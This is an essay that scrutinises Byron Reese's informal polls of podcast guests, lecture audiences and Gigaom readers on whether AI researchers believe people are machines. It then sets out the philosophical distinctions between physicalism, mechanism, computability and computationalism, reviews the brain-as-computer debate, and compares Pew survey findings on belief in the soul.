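# Do AI researchers believe the human mind is a machine? The surveys, and what the answer implies for general AI

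## The reported gap and the informal polls behind it

Mechanism about the mind is the thesis that the mind works entirely through the organised physical activity of its parts, as a machine does. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often report that nearly all AI researchers accept this thesis and that most other people reject it. They say this difference explains why researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The claim comes largely from Byron Reese, a technology entrepreneur who ran the research firm Gigaom and made the claim central to his book *The Fourth Age: Smart Robots, Conscious Computers, and the Future of Humanity* (2018).

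Reese said on the podcast of the software company Squirro that researchers who predict what machines will become reason from a "core assumption" that they are machines themselves. Listeners who don't know this, he said, may mistake the predictions for superior knowledge and find them frightening. If he is right, forecasts of AGI rest partly on a philosophical belief, and people who don't share it have grounds to discount them. AI and Faith, a group that argues for religious voices in debates on AI, repeats the claim from Reese's book in a strong form. It says that almost all AI practitioners think that the universe consists only of atoms, that humans are a kind of machine and that the self is an illusion, while three quarters of humanity believe none of this. The group concludes that any discussion of AI ethics has to include people of faith, because materialists otherwise dominate it.

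Academics do not agree on what would qualify as AGI, according to Bergmann and Downie's IBM explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024). It describes AGI as a hypothetical stage at which an AI system "can match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". The expected date of AGI therefore varies with the definition as well as with the expert, as Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025) points out. Reese uses the term loosely, but his meaning is close to IBM's. He means the AI of science fiction, such as C-3PO or Commander Data, which can do what a human can do, as opposed to narrow AI, which does one specific thing.

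A poll supports conclusions about a wider group only if the people who answered resemble that group in the respects that matter. Survey researchers usually try to get such a representative sample by drawing names at random from a list of the whole group, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as the people in a lecture hall or the readers of a newsletter. Its result may be right, but the method does not ensure that, and adding more people of the same sort does not help.

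Convenience samples can be useful if the publisher labels them as such. Elon University's *Elon’s Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study* announced the results of one from the summer of 2018, in which 979 technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists gave their views on AI. The announcement describes the canvass as non-random and its results as "not projectable". The canvass asked whether advancing AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them". This is a mild case of a common wording fault, the double-barrelled question, which combines two claims so that a respondent who accepts only one cannot answer accurately.

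### What Reese asked, and whom

Reese drew on three groups. He asked guests on his Gigaom interview podcast, *Voices in AI* (2017), recurring questions, and he asked audiences at his lectures for a show of hands. Gigaom also surveyed its readers about AI, and Reese read out the results in the *AI Minute*, a series of very short broadcasts.

He reported the guest and audience figures in interviews about his book. Wiltz (2018) spoke to him in August of that year for *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, an article in the trade publication Design News. Two other interviews were podcast episodes that share the book's title. Anthropologists hosted This Anthro Life's *The Fourth Age* (2020). Squirro's *The Fourth Age* is undated, but it also covers a later book of his, so it is probably the most recent of the three.

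| Question | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "do you believe general intelligence is possible?" | 100 podcast guests | 97 yes, 3 no | Squirro |
| "Do you believe we're going to build a general intelligence?" | More than 100 podcast guests | 95% yes | This Anthro Life |
| Is AGI possible "given all the techniques we now have"? | Podcast guests | Most said no; no count | Wiltz |
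| "do you believe people are machines?" | Podcast guests | "almost a scornful" of course; no count | This Anthro Life |
| "who here believes you are a machine?" | General audiences | About 20% yes | Squirro |
| Who believes that people are machines? | General audiences, show of hands | 15%, in the host's words | This Anthro Life |
| Brain, mind and consciousness "are completely mechanistic, and they can be replicated by machines" | Gigaom readers, mainly business people; no sample size | 10% yes, 50% no, 40% don't know | Gigaom |
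| "Can computers be conscious?" | The same readers | 20% yes, 35% no, 45% don't know | Gigaom |

Reese gave two different counts of the guests who did not believe that anyone could build a general intelligence. In March 2020 he spoke of "five people on my show", and in the Squirro interview he said there were three. If the Squirro interview is the later one, the figures are inconsistent, because a running count cannot fall unless someone revises it. Reese gave both figures in conversation, and they are best read as meaning that nearly all his guests thought a general intelligence could be built.

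The only source for the 15% is the transcript of the 2020 interview. In it, Reese says that he asks general audiences for a show of hands on whether people are machines, and that there was "a big disconnect", but he gives no number. A moment later, the host gives 15% as the share of audience members who think that AGI can be built, which is a different question from the one Reese had asked. Reese did not correct him. The transcriber may have dropped a figure from Reese's sentence.

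### How an answer about AGI became an answer about people

Reese also uses the headline figure as the answer to two different questions. Early in the Squirro interview, he says that 97 of his 100 guests said general intelligence is possible. A few minutes later, he describes asking lecture audiences whether they believe they are machines. He then says that "97% of my AI people say, yes", and contrasts this with the 20% of the general public. He mentions no second count between the two statements. He did something similar in 2020, when he first reported that 95% of his guests expected a general intelligence and later placed himself among the "5% of my guests who don't believe we're machines".

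This weakens Reese's explanation more than it does the percentage. Reese argues that researchers expect AGI because they think people are machines. Testing this requires two separate answers from each guest, to show whether the guests who said yes to one question also said yes to the other. If the figure for one belief is copied from the figure for the other, the two will match, but the match is no evidence that either belief produces the other. The comparison with the public also fails, because it sets the guests' answers about AGI beside the audiences' answers about themselves.

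Reese's own remarks suggest that the two answers could differ. In one of his short broadcasts for Gigaom, he called it an open question whether an AGI would need to be conscious. A guest might then expect a machine that does everything people can do and still hold that human consciousness is more than machinery. The opposite combination is also possible, and one of the dissenting guests seems to have held it. According to Reese, this guest argued that we are unlikely to build a brain because a single neuron may be more complicated than a supercomputer and may operate at the Planck scale, roughly the smallest length that has a meaning in present physics. That is a doubt about engineering. A neuron is a physical part however complicated it is and whatever scale it operates at, so people would still be machines even if nobody could copy them.

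Another dissenter, the investor and writer Esther Dyson, raised a quite different objection, telling Reese that machines do not have souls. Reese described the two replies as "a range of opinions about why we are not machines", but only Dyson's is clearly about that.

Reese does say that he asked guests directly whether people are machines. He recalled in 2020 that they answered with something close to scorn, asking what else people would be, since any other view is unscientific or requires "magical thinking". There is no reason to doubt that many guests talked this way, and the share who hold this view may well be high. But he gave no figure, and scornful replies are easier to remember than hesitant ones.

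At least one recorded reply was too hesitant to count as a yes or a no. In Gigaom's *Episode 111*, Reese put what he called "the question I always ask" to Robert Brooker, the chairman of an industrial software company: "do you believe people are machines, and therefore machines already are conscious, we are?" This combines two questions and assumes that the answer to one follows from the answer to the other. Brooker replied that he did not know. He suspected that "consciousness" is a placeholder word, like the ether that physicists once supposed light to travel through, and said that if pain is only the firing of neurons, then the brain is a machine. He also allowed that there might be something more, perhaps an undiscovered force of nature, and thought it impossible to tell while the brain remains so poorly understood.

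The question also changed from one episode to the next. In episode 49 of Voices in AI, Reese asked Ali Azarbayejani whether it might be impossible to build an artificial mind in a machine. Azarbayejani called this a philosophical question and distinguished at least two schools of thought. He described the prevailing one, that AGI is only a matter of scale, as "a big assumption". It is unclear whether Reese counted that as a yes or a no. Gigaom published transcripts of the show, so a reader could still record what Reese asked each guest and count the replies to each question separately, which would be more useful than either of the remembered totals.

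Adding one condition to the question turned a nearly unanimous yes into a majority no. In August 2018, Reese told Design News that he asked everybody on the show whether AGI is possible "given all the techniques we now have". Wiltz quotes him as saying that most guests said no. They thought that improving narrow AI would only yield better narrow AI and that AGI would take "a completely different thing". This does not contradict the 97%, because a person can think AGI possible some day and also think that the methods of 2018 would not lead to it. But retellings that give only the 97% leave readers with the impression that the profession thought it was on the way to AGI. Brooker, a regular listener, had the impression that most guests placed AGI a hundred years off or more.

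### Who the guests were

Some of Reese's "AI people" were AI researchers or scientists, as the usual retelling describes them, but others came to AI through business, design or journalism, and a number held several roles at once. Oren Etzioni, the guest of episode 2, was a professor of computer science, the chief executive of a research institute and a partner in a venture capital firm. The next guest was Mark Rolston, whom Gigaom introduced as a renowned designer and a founder of the design firm argodesign. By episode 7, the show had also featured Jared Ficklin, another argodesign partner, whose achievements, as listed by Gigaom, included a skatepark and a TED talk on visualising music with fire. A page of early episodes, with Gigaom's *Episode 38* at the top, lists Hugo Larochelle, a research scientist at Google Brain, next to Robert Mittendorf, who invests in healthcare companies.

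By a rough count from the episode list, seven of the twenty guests in episodes 79 to 98 of Voices in AI are listed with posts in AI research at a university or an industrial laboratory: Ilya Sutskever, Pieter Abbeel, Max Welling, Margaret Mitchell, David Cox, Norman Sadeh and Mazin Gilbert. A few more, such as Doug Lenat, who ran the company Cycorp, had earlier research careers. Counted generously, AI researchers make up about half of the guests. The rest include three futurists, a professor of molecular medicine, an AI educator and Adobe's head of AI strategy. Dyson, the one dissenter Reese named in these interviews, was not an AI researcher either.

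The mixture of guests has little effect on the number. Suppose half of the hundred guests were researchers. If all three dissenters were researchers, 47 of 50 researchers said yes (94%); if none were, all 50 did. So if Reese's total is right, agreement that AGI is possible must have been very high among the researchers on the show, on any plausible split. It is harder to generalize from them to the thousands of researchers who did not come on the show.

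A standard calculation helps to show the size of that difficulty. Imagine that Reese had drawn his hundred guests at random from all AI researchers and that 97 had said yes. Chance alone could then have made the sample somewhat more or less favourable than the profession. A 95% confidence interval states the range of true shares that fit the result tolerably well. The lower limit is the share at which a sample of 100 would contain 97 or more yeses only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which it would contain 97 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 97 of 100 the interval runs from about 91% to 99%. (For 95 of 100 it runs from about 89% to 98%, so the difference between Reese's two totals would mean little even in a proper survey.)

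The precision of that interval depends entirely on a random draw, and there was none. Reese or his staff chose whom to invite, and the guests chose whether to accept an hour's conversation about conscious computers and the future of humanity. Well-known enthusiasts are more likely to appear than researchers who find such talk idle. Nobody has measured how strongly this tilted the answers, and the interval doesn't account for it, so it would be a mistake to print "97%, plus or minus a few points" as a finding about the field.

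The polls of lecture audiences share this weakness and have others. People who attend a talk on AI are not a cross-section of the public, and in a show of hands they can see how their neighbours vote. The wording may also have lowered the share who said yes. When Reese explained the public's view in 2020, he described the choice as one between being "simply a bag of chemicals and electrical impulse" and being "something more". Few people will choose the first description. It is not known whether he used those words on stage, but such wording could have strongly affected the result.

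### The reader poll

Gigaom's reader survey is the best of this evidence in one respect, because it has fixed wording and a separate "don't know" option. Reese described the readers as mainly business people with an interest in technology, but gave no sample size. The survey probably dates from the spring of 2018. The broadcasts give a day and month but no year, but Gigaom's series still consisted of short news digests in June 2017, and Reese presented the survey in a later format.

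The ninth and last item stated that the human brain, the human mind and human consciousness are completely mechanistic and that machines can replicate them. Ten per cent of readers agreed, 50% disagreed and 40% did not know. Reese read this as five to one against. The 10% who agreed are half the 20% he reports from his lectures. This is the right comparison because undecided people in a show of hands keep their hands down and count as noes. Dropping the undecided, as Reese did in forming his ratio, raises agreement in the poll to 10 of the remaining 60, or 17%. That is closer to the lecture figure but does not confirm it, because the lecture figure counts the undecided as noes.

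The wording probably accounts for part of that difference. The item combines at least four claims: that the brain is mechanistic, that the mind is, that consciousness is, and that machines can replicate all of them. Someone who thinks the brain is a mechanism but consciousness is a mystery has to answer no or "don't know". So does someone who thinks people are entirely machines but doubts that engineers could ever build one. Readers who agreed accepted every claim, so at least 10% of readers accept each one. The 50% figure doesn't show how many reject any particular claim. Reese concluded that most readers with an opinion "think we are something different than a purely mechanistic system", but some of them may have objected only to the claim that machines can replicate us.

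The 40% of readers who were undecided deserve more notice than they usually get. These readers did not avoid opinions in general. When the same survey asked how they felt about warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, Gigaom reported that well under 1% chose "I don't know", although people know their own feelings better than they know the nature of the mind. Asked whether consciousness is uniquely human, 50% said yes, 25% said no and 25% did not know, according to Gigaom. On whether computers can be conscious, 45% were undecided. The five-to-one ratio covers only the 60% of readers who gave an opinion. If the other 40% had made up their minds, the share who agreed could have been anywhere between 10% and 50%.

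Reese reasoned that anyone who thinks a computer can become conscious must hold a mechanistic view, "ergo people are machines". He noted that the 20% who said yes to the question about conscious computers came close to the share of Americans, about 18.5%, who in his account believe that the universe is completely mechanistic and that life evolved without any intervention. He gave no source for the 18.5%, and that belief has at least as much to do with evolution as with the mind. His inference can be checked against the direct question, whose result was reported in the next day's broadcast. Only half as many readers agreed with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of those who thought that computers can be conscious declined to call brain, mind and consciousness completely mechanistic and replicable. Those readers may have been inconsistent, or the bundled wording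 may have put them off. Either way, their answers about computers were a poor guide to their views about people, and the 97% figure has the same problem.

Reese's figures for people outside AI all lie between 10% and 20%. In AI and Faith's retelling, "three quarters" reject the view, which would leave at most a quarter who accept it. In all of these figures, people who call themselves machines are a minority. But the figures measure different things in groups that were not chosen to represent the public, so their rough similarity is no substitute for a survey.

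### Reese's explanation and his own position

Reese was puzzled that knowledgeable people drew opposite conclusions about AI, and he decided, as he told Design News, that "it's not that they know different things; it's that they believe different things". He does not claim that his guests are better informed than his audiences, and he traces both groups' beliefs largely to habits of thought. Most of his guests are "used to breaking down complex things into simple parts", and they expect the parts, put back together, to give the whole. They reason that if someone copied every neuron of a brain into a computer and set all the states correctly, the result would be that person. Lecture audiences feel that such a copy lacks something, which they variously call a soul, a life force, consciousness or a strong form of emergence (the appearance in a whole of properties that the parts do not explain).

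Reese argues that if people are machines, somebody will one day build a mechanical person, and that if they are not, no machine will ever do what a person does. But he told Gigaom listeners that estimates of when AGI might arrive ran from five to five hundred years, and he gave five distinct reasons for the spread. Two of the reasons are separate from the question of whether people are machines: whether today's narrow AI is already on a path to AGI and, in the broadcast Gigaom ran the day before, how highly people rate human abilities such as creativity.

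He agrees with his audiences, and his reasons are three things he says nobody understands: how brains work, how they give rise to minds with abilities such as creativity that no single cell has, and how people can be conscious and feel warmth when a thermometer only measures temperature. To illustrate the first, he likes to cite OpenWorm, a project to model the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. By his account, its members were still unsure after some twenty years that it could succeed. He has expressed his view with varying firmness. In 2018 he said that he did not disbelieve in AGI but saw no evidence for it, and that if it was possible at all it would have to evolve, because he did not think anyone could engineer it. In 2020 he told This Anthro Life that people might be machines for all he knew, but that he had "no reason to believe" it. He told Squirro that he was "absolutely" in the no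 camp.

Reese reports that nearly everyone he interviewed disagrees with him, which counts somewhat in favour of his testimony because it doesn't inflate support for his own side. But his book's argument depends on a wide gap between AI people and everyone else, and his round figures at both extremes provide one. He has insisted that there is "no middle ground", since either one can make a human in a laboratory or one cannot. *The Fourth Age* itself, though, offers three answers to the question of what humans are, according to AI and Faith's summary. The middle one, "animals", is that all living things have something beyond electrochemistry, and it doesn't set humans apart. Brooker and two in five of Gigaom's readers also declined to choose a side.

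## What it can mean to say that the mind is a machine

Someone who answers yes to "do you believe people are machines?" may be accepting any of at least five claims about the mind. Most of these claims do not follow from one another, so two people can agree on one and disagree on others without either being inconsistent.

**Physicalism** is the thesis that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical. More exactly, two worlds alike in every physical respect would also be alike in every mental respect. Dualists deny this. Substance dualists think the mind is a separate thing, such as a soul, while property dualists think the brain has mental properties over and above its physical ones.

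**Mechanism** adds that the mind works through the organised physical activity of parts. A physicalist can reject this, for instance by holding that the brain's activity doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs. Mechanism entails physicalism only if it covers everything about the mind, including subjective experience (there being something it is like to be a person, or any other system). Someone can be a mechanist about the mind's workings and a property dualist about experience if they think that physical parts do all the perceiving, remembering and deciding, and that experience is a non-physical by-product of this activity.

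**Computability of the mind** is the thesis that a digital computer could in principle reproduce how a mind's outputs depend on its inputs. The inputs are whatever reaches the senses, and the outputs are what the person says and does. "In principle" means ignoring limits of memory, speed and cost. The thesis is compatible even with substance dualism, because a computer could also reproduce a soul's responses if they were regular enough.

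**Computationalism** is the stronger claim that thinking is itself a kind of computation. Rescorla (2024), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes it as the position that the mind is a computational system. If the computation is of the kind that digital computers perform, computationalism entails computability. Computability doesn't entail computationalism, because a computer can simulate a process that is not itself a computation. Functionalism, a closely related thesis, holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and normally causes distress and avoidance. Many people hold both computationalism and functionalism, but neither entails the other. A mental state could have a role that no computation captures, and someone who thinks that reasoning is computation may still deny that the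 feeling of pain consists in its role.

The last claim is that **a machine could have subjective experience**. If people are machines, the claim is true, because people have experiences, but that does not show that a computer could have them. The claim also does not entail physicalism. In 1950 Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, considered the objection that only people have souls, and replied that God could presumably give a soul to a machine. A property dualist can suppose, without appealing to God, that a law of nature attaches experience to any system with the right organisation. Reese infers that if computers can be conscious, people are machines, but this does not follow.

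### From Descartes to the digital computer

René Descartes published his *Discourse on the Method* in 1637, over three hundred years before the founding work in AI (Wheeler 2008, *God's Machines*). He regarded animals and the human body as machines but denied that a machine could have a human mind. He argued that a machine acts through the arrangement of its parts and needs a different arrangement for each kind of action, whereas reason is a general instrument that serves in any situation. Reason lets people reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to them and adapt to "all the contingencies of life", in the translation quoted in The Spectator's *What exactly do we mean by the mind?* Descartes thought no machine could contain enough arrangements to do the same, so its limited conversation and versatility would always distinguish it from a person.

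The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped the exception for the mind in *Man a Machine* (1748). He pointed out that illness, drugs and food alter a person's thoughts, and concluded that thinking depends on the organisation of the body. He believed that suitably organised matter could feel, so he could call people machines without denying that they have experiences.

Turing's work of 1936 weakened Descartes's premise that every kind of action needs its own arrangement of parts. Turing described a single machine with fixed parts that, given the right instructions, could do the work of any number of special-purpose machines. Whether instructions could ever produce human versatility remained open. In 1950 he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He allowed only digital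 computers as the machine, partly because a broader definition might have included human beings. This made the question much more precise, but it also moved it away from La Mettrie's claim that people are machines of some kind. Turing was asking whether digital computers could do what people do.

### Narrow and wide mechanism

In 1936 Turing described what is now called a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a control unit with a finite number of internal states. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, lists its six basic operations: moving the tape one square to the left, moving it one square to the right, reading a symbol, writing a symbol, changing state and halting. A finite list of instructions determines what the machine does next, given its state and the symbol under the head. A universal Turing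 machine reads the instructions of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. An ordinary digital computer can do the same, except that its memory is limited.

Turing proved that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, but not that it can imitate every machine, brains included. The Church-Turing thesis, which he and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity from a person who follows it with pencil and paper. The thesis therefore concerns what a clerk can do by rote. It sets no limit on machines, because a machine might have basic operations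 that no clerk could perform. Copeland uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for inferring from the thesis that a Turing machine could simulate the brain, and he finds this inference in the work of philosophers with opposing views, including John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland.

Some precisely defined tasks are beyond every Turing machine. The standard example is the halting problem: determining, for any Turing machine and any input, whether the machine will eventually stop. Number all the Turing machines and suppose that one of them, *H*, could solve the problem. One could then build a machine *D* that takes a number *n* and uses *H* to find out whether machine *n* halts when given its own number. If machine *n* halts, *D* runs for ever, and if machine *n* runs for ever, *D* halts. But *D* is a Turing machine too, so it has a number, *d*. Given *d*, *D* halts if and only if it does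 not halt. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing imagined machines that could answer, in a single basic operation, a problem no Turing machine can solve. He called them O-machines and the component that supplies the answer an oracle, but he didn't explain how an oracle might work. Like a Turing machine, an O-machine follows a finite program step by step, but no Turing machine can reproduce everything it does. If the brain contained an oracle, the mind would be a machine that no digital computer could match.

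Copeland distinguishes narrow from wide mechanism. Narrow mechanism is the thesis that the mind is a machine equivalent to a Turing machine, so that a Turing machine could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Wide mechanism is the thesis that the mind is a machine of some kind, possibly one that no Turing machine can match.

Copeland argues that whether any physical process exceeds the powers of a Turing machine is an empirical question, which a theorem about what human clerks can compute can't settle. He does not claim that brains contain oracles, and nobody has shown that they do. Newman made a similar point at a 1949 discussion in Manchester, the notes of which were published as Turing and others' *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He told Polanyi that logic cannot solve the mind-machine problem and that people have to work on it experimentally.

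The word "mechanical" makes the distinction easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that logicians use it as a synonym for "effective", which makes it sound absurd to ask whether a machine could do something that isn't mechanical. In a survey, a computer scientist may read "completely mechanistic" as "computable", while someone without that training reads it as "made of working parts".

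### Four test cases

Imagined cases help show how little follows from each claim. In the table, "open" means that a person can accept the claim and still answer either way.

| Claim | Would an atom-by-atom copy of a person have the same mental life? | Would a computer simulation of a brain think? | Could a mind respond in ways that no digital computer could reproduce? | Could a robot behave exactly like a person and experience nothing? |
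|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Mechanism about the mind's workings | It would work the same way; experience is open | Open | Open | Open |
| Computability of the mind | Open | Open | No | Open |
| Computationalism | It would think the same way, if the brain does the computing | Yes, if it performs the same computation | No, if the computation is of the digital kind | Open |
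| Functionalism about every mental state | Yes, if brain states fill the roles | Yes, if its states fill the same roles | Open | No, if its inner states fill the same roles |
| A machine could have experience | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Reese uses the atom-by-atom copy to explain what it means to think of people as machines. In *The Big Questions* (2018), an excerpt from his book, he writes that the copy would turn up at the office the next day with a packed lunch. Physicalists have to go further and say that the copy would also feel as the original does, apart from whatever depends on the past. (It would seem to remember a childhood that it never had.) They must then explain why an arrangement of atoms should feel like anything at all. But someone can expect the copy to have experiences without being a physicalist, as a property dualist will if they believe that laws connect brains with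 experience. The case most clearly identifies people who expect the copy to lack a soul.

Reese's next example, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a poorer test. A device takes a traveller apart cell by cell and builds an identical person on Mars. Reese writes that people who believe they are machines find nothing troubling in this, and that anyone who would refuse to step in has to say what the scanner misses. But someone who believes they are a machine can refuse without thinking the scanner misses anything, because two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. An exact replica of a car is a second car, even though nobody thinks the first one had a soul.

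The example of a simulated hurricane shows the difference between computability and computationalism. A computer can calculate the course of a hurricane in as much detail as anyone likes without making anything wet. Copeland reports that writers also use the motion of the planets and the digestion of pizza to make this point. He attributes to Searle the view that a computer can likewise simulate the brain perfectly, although the brain itself is not computing. Computationalists have to explain why thinking is different. They usually answer that a simulated multiplication of seven by eight gives the real product, 56, because multiplying consists only in getting from the right symbols to the right symbols, whereas a hurricane consists of moving air and water. Searle's Chinese room argument concerns whether understanding a sentence is more like multiplication or more like a hurricane.

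If no computer could calculate the physics of the human brain, computability would be false, but physicalism and mechanism could still be true. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain's physics is uncomputable in this way. Anyone who accepts computability has to explain either why the brain contains no uncomputable process or why such a process would not affect what people say and do.

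A robot that behaves like a person but experiences nothing is a problem mainly for functionalists. They can accept that outward behaviour isn't enough for experience, since a machine might produce the right responses from a gigantic list. But they must deny that a robot with the same inner organisation as a person could feel nothing, and they have to explain why organisation guarantees feeling. Physicalists can accept such a robot because it differs physically from a person, but not an exact physical copy without experience, which philosophers call a zombie. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, distinguishes these cases with a hierarchy of versions of Turing's test. The lowest level requires a machine to imitate fragments of what people do. Higher levels require conversation, then full bodily behaviour, then the same inner workings, and finally a match in every observable physical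 fact.

People who believe that some machine could have experiences can accept that this robot has none. But they have to say which machines could, and how anyone would know. Closer To Truth's *Turing's Imitation, Machine Thought and the Hidden Mind* recounts that the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, as opposed to merely signalling it. Turing answered in 1950 that the only way to be certain that a machine thinks would be to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. Most of us still credit other people with minds. Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he denied that anyone had to solve it before testing whether machines could think. His reply shows that it is unfair to demand certainty, but it gives no reason to think that the robot feels.

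### Whether the brain is a computer

Neuroscientists have long disputed whether "the brain is a computer" is a literal statement or a metaphor. Brette (2022) argues in *Brains as Computers* that it is a metaphor. He defines a computer as a programmable thing, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully specifies the system's behaviour in advance. To call the brain literally a computer, one would have to identify programs in it and say who or what can change them at will. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, a dualist, thought that the mind programs the brain. Brette finds no other candidate for the programmer. Evolution selects among random structural changes and does not write instructions. Learning doesn't qualify either, because it alters a brain only in ways that the brain's own processes allow. A cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

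Penfield held that the brain is a computer and that the mind is not part of it, so his answers to a survey about brains would have been a poor guide to his view of minds.

Brette was replying to Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, whose contribution appears in the same special issue, Matassi, Mishra and Martinez's *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (2023). Richards and Lillicrap call the debate useless because the two sides use different definitions. Outside computer science, they argue, "computer" suggests a device that processes symbols one step at a time, which is very unlike a brain. Computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. Brains qualify, they say, because a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, given enough time, and because networks of real neurons can presumably do whatever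 artificial neural networks can. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, an opinion piece in the New York Times, similarly complains that critics often have only the serial, stored-program machine in mind.

Brette objects that "could in theory" is too generous a standard. Somebody could in theory wire a heap of electronic components to compute any given function, but the heap is not a computer until it has a way to take instructions. This objection works better against the argument from neural networks than against the person with the pencil, who does take instructions. In 2022 Brette conceded that an educated person following a procedure for multiplication might literally be a computer, in a trivial sense. But in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, he denies that either a brain or a person can literally be one.

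Brette's other argument, which does not depend on the word "computer", is that much of what happens according to physical law is not algorithmic. An algorithm is a finite set of elementary operations applied in a certain order. The planets move according to laws of motion, but they do not execute steps. A computer can calculate the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane by solving equations in small increments of time, but the voltage itself does not change in increments. In his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette compares a row of dominoes with a tent. One might call the dominoes' response to a push algorithmic, but not the tent's, although physics describes both exactly.

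So the dispute is only partly about words. Richards and Lillicrap's definition concerns what a brain can do. A brain that could run any program might also do other things, so seeing a face need not consist in running a program, and a digital computer might not be able to reproduce everything the brain does. Even a dualist could accept that brains are computers in their sense. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the question of computationalism, which is Brette's question whether perception and decision are built from elementary operations. If they are not, physicalism and mechanism could still be true. Computability would also remain an open question, and Brette himself treats it as one when he calls it "not so obvious" that algorithms can entirely capture behaviour.

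### Objections to the word "machine"

Some people refuse to call themselves machines because the word ordinarily implies a designer. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, describes a machine as an artifact that someone makes for a purpose, using knowledge and planning. He argues that organisms have no engineer, and that this affects how neurons work and are organised. A biologist who rejects the word for this reason is denying that people were designed, and may still be a thorough physicalist.

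The word "machine" also suggests rigidity. To do something mechanically is to do it without thought, and the machines most people know best repeat a few fixed operations. Bongard and Levin argue in "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines", their contribution to the special issue, that the contrast between organisms and machines depends on an outdated idea of machines. A respondent could therefore change their answer from no to yes because machines had become more flexible, without changing their beliefs about people.

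Finally, "machine" can sound like a judgement of worth. Reese notes that people who accept the description are quick to warn against hearing it as an insult. He quotes the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who wrote that human beings are machines and no more sacred than "a Pontiac, a mousetrap, or a South Bend Lathe". Physicalism does not entail that humans are no more sacred than these objects, since a thing can matter a great deal whatever it is made of. Reese also quotes the Dalai Lama, who said that humans are not machines because they have feelings and need affection. A mechanist could agree that people have those feelings and needs.

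Reese's own three-way question about what people are has a similar weakness. Choosing "human" means accepting that the body is a machine but believing that something else sets people apart. Reese suggests several candidates, including a soul, which would make the respondent a dualist, and a by-product of the brain's complexity, which many physicalists would accept. Two people could therefore choose "human" and disagree about physicalism.

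### What the Gigaom item asked

Gigaom's question to its readers about brain, mind and consciousness covers most of the five claims. Calling the brain "completely mechanistic" applies mechanism to an organ, which a dualist can also accept. Saying the same of the mind applies mechanism to how the mind works. Including consciousness extends it to experience, which brings in physicalism.

The rest of the item, the claim that machines can replicate all three, is harder to classify. If "machines" means digital computers and "replicate" means producing the same responses, the claim amounts to computability. If a replica of a mind has to think, a respondent who says yes about computers needs something like computationalism or functionalism to support that answer. To replicate consciousness, a machine must have experiences. A respondent who was thinking of an artificial brain made of living cells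 could agree that machines can do all of this and still reject both computability and computationalism.

The answer options created a further problem. As Reese read them out, the negative one was "No, that's definitely not true, there's something else going on." He may have been paraphrasing, but if readers saw those words, anyone who answered no was both rejecting the item and agreeing that there was "something else going on". A physicalist who thinks the mind is wholly mechanical but that only naturally grown tissue can feel would then have no comfortable answer except "don't know", despite having a definite opinion on every part of the question.

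## Surveys on whether the mind is more than the brain

Pollsters, psychologists and philosophers have asked about the mind more carefully than Reese did, and they publish the wording of their questions. In most of the groups they surveyed, a large share of people, often a majority, accepted some statement that is hard to reconcile with physicalism, though the share depends heavily on the statement.

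### The public and the soul

Pew Research Center (2023) found that 83% of US adults believe people have a soul or spirit "in addition to their physical body". It also found that 81% believe there is something spiritual beyond the natural world, and 74% believe there are some things science cannot explain. Pew weights the answers to match the adult population in gender, race, education, religious affiliation and other respects, so the figures represent US adults as a whole.

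Pew asked about souls again in 2023-24. Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025) gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points for figures about people who believe in a soul. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 people to be that precise. Sampling error therefore has little effect on these results, and the main difficulty is knowing what people mean when they say they believe in a soul.

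In Pew's 2023 survey, 17% of adults did not affirm a belief in the soul. That is close to the 15% to 20% of Reese's lecture audiences who are said to have called themselves machines, but believing in a soul and considering oneself a machine are not opposites. Someone who rejects souls may still be a property dualist or object to the word "machine". Someone among the 83% who believe in a soul may think of it as whatever survives death and believe the brain does the perceiving, remembering and reasoning, which makes them a mechanist about how the mind works. We can't work out from Pew's figure how many Americans reject mechanism, because we don't know how many people hold each of these views.

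Similar beliefs are common elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* reports a survey published in May 2025. It covered 50,000 people in 36 countries, according to Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries*. Pew found that adults in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were among the most likely to say there is life after death. In most of the countries, a majority also agreed that there is something spiritual beyond the natural world.

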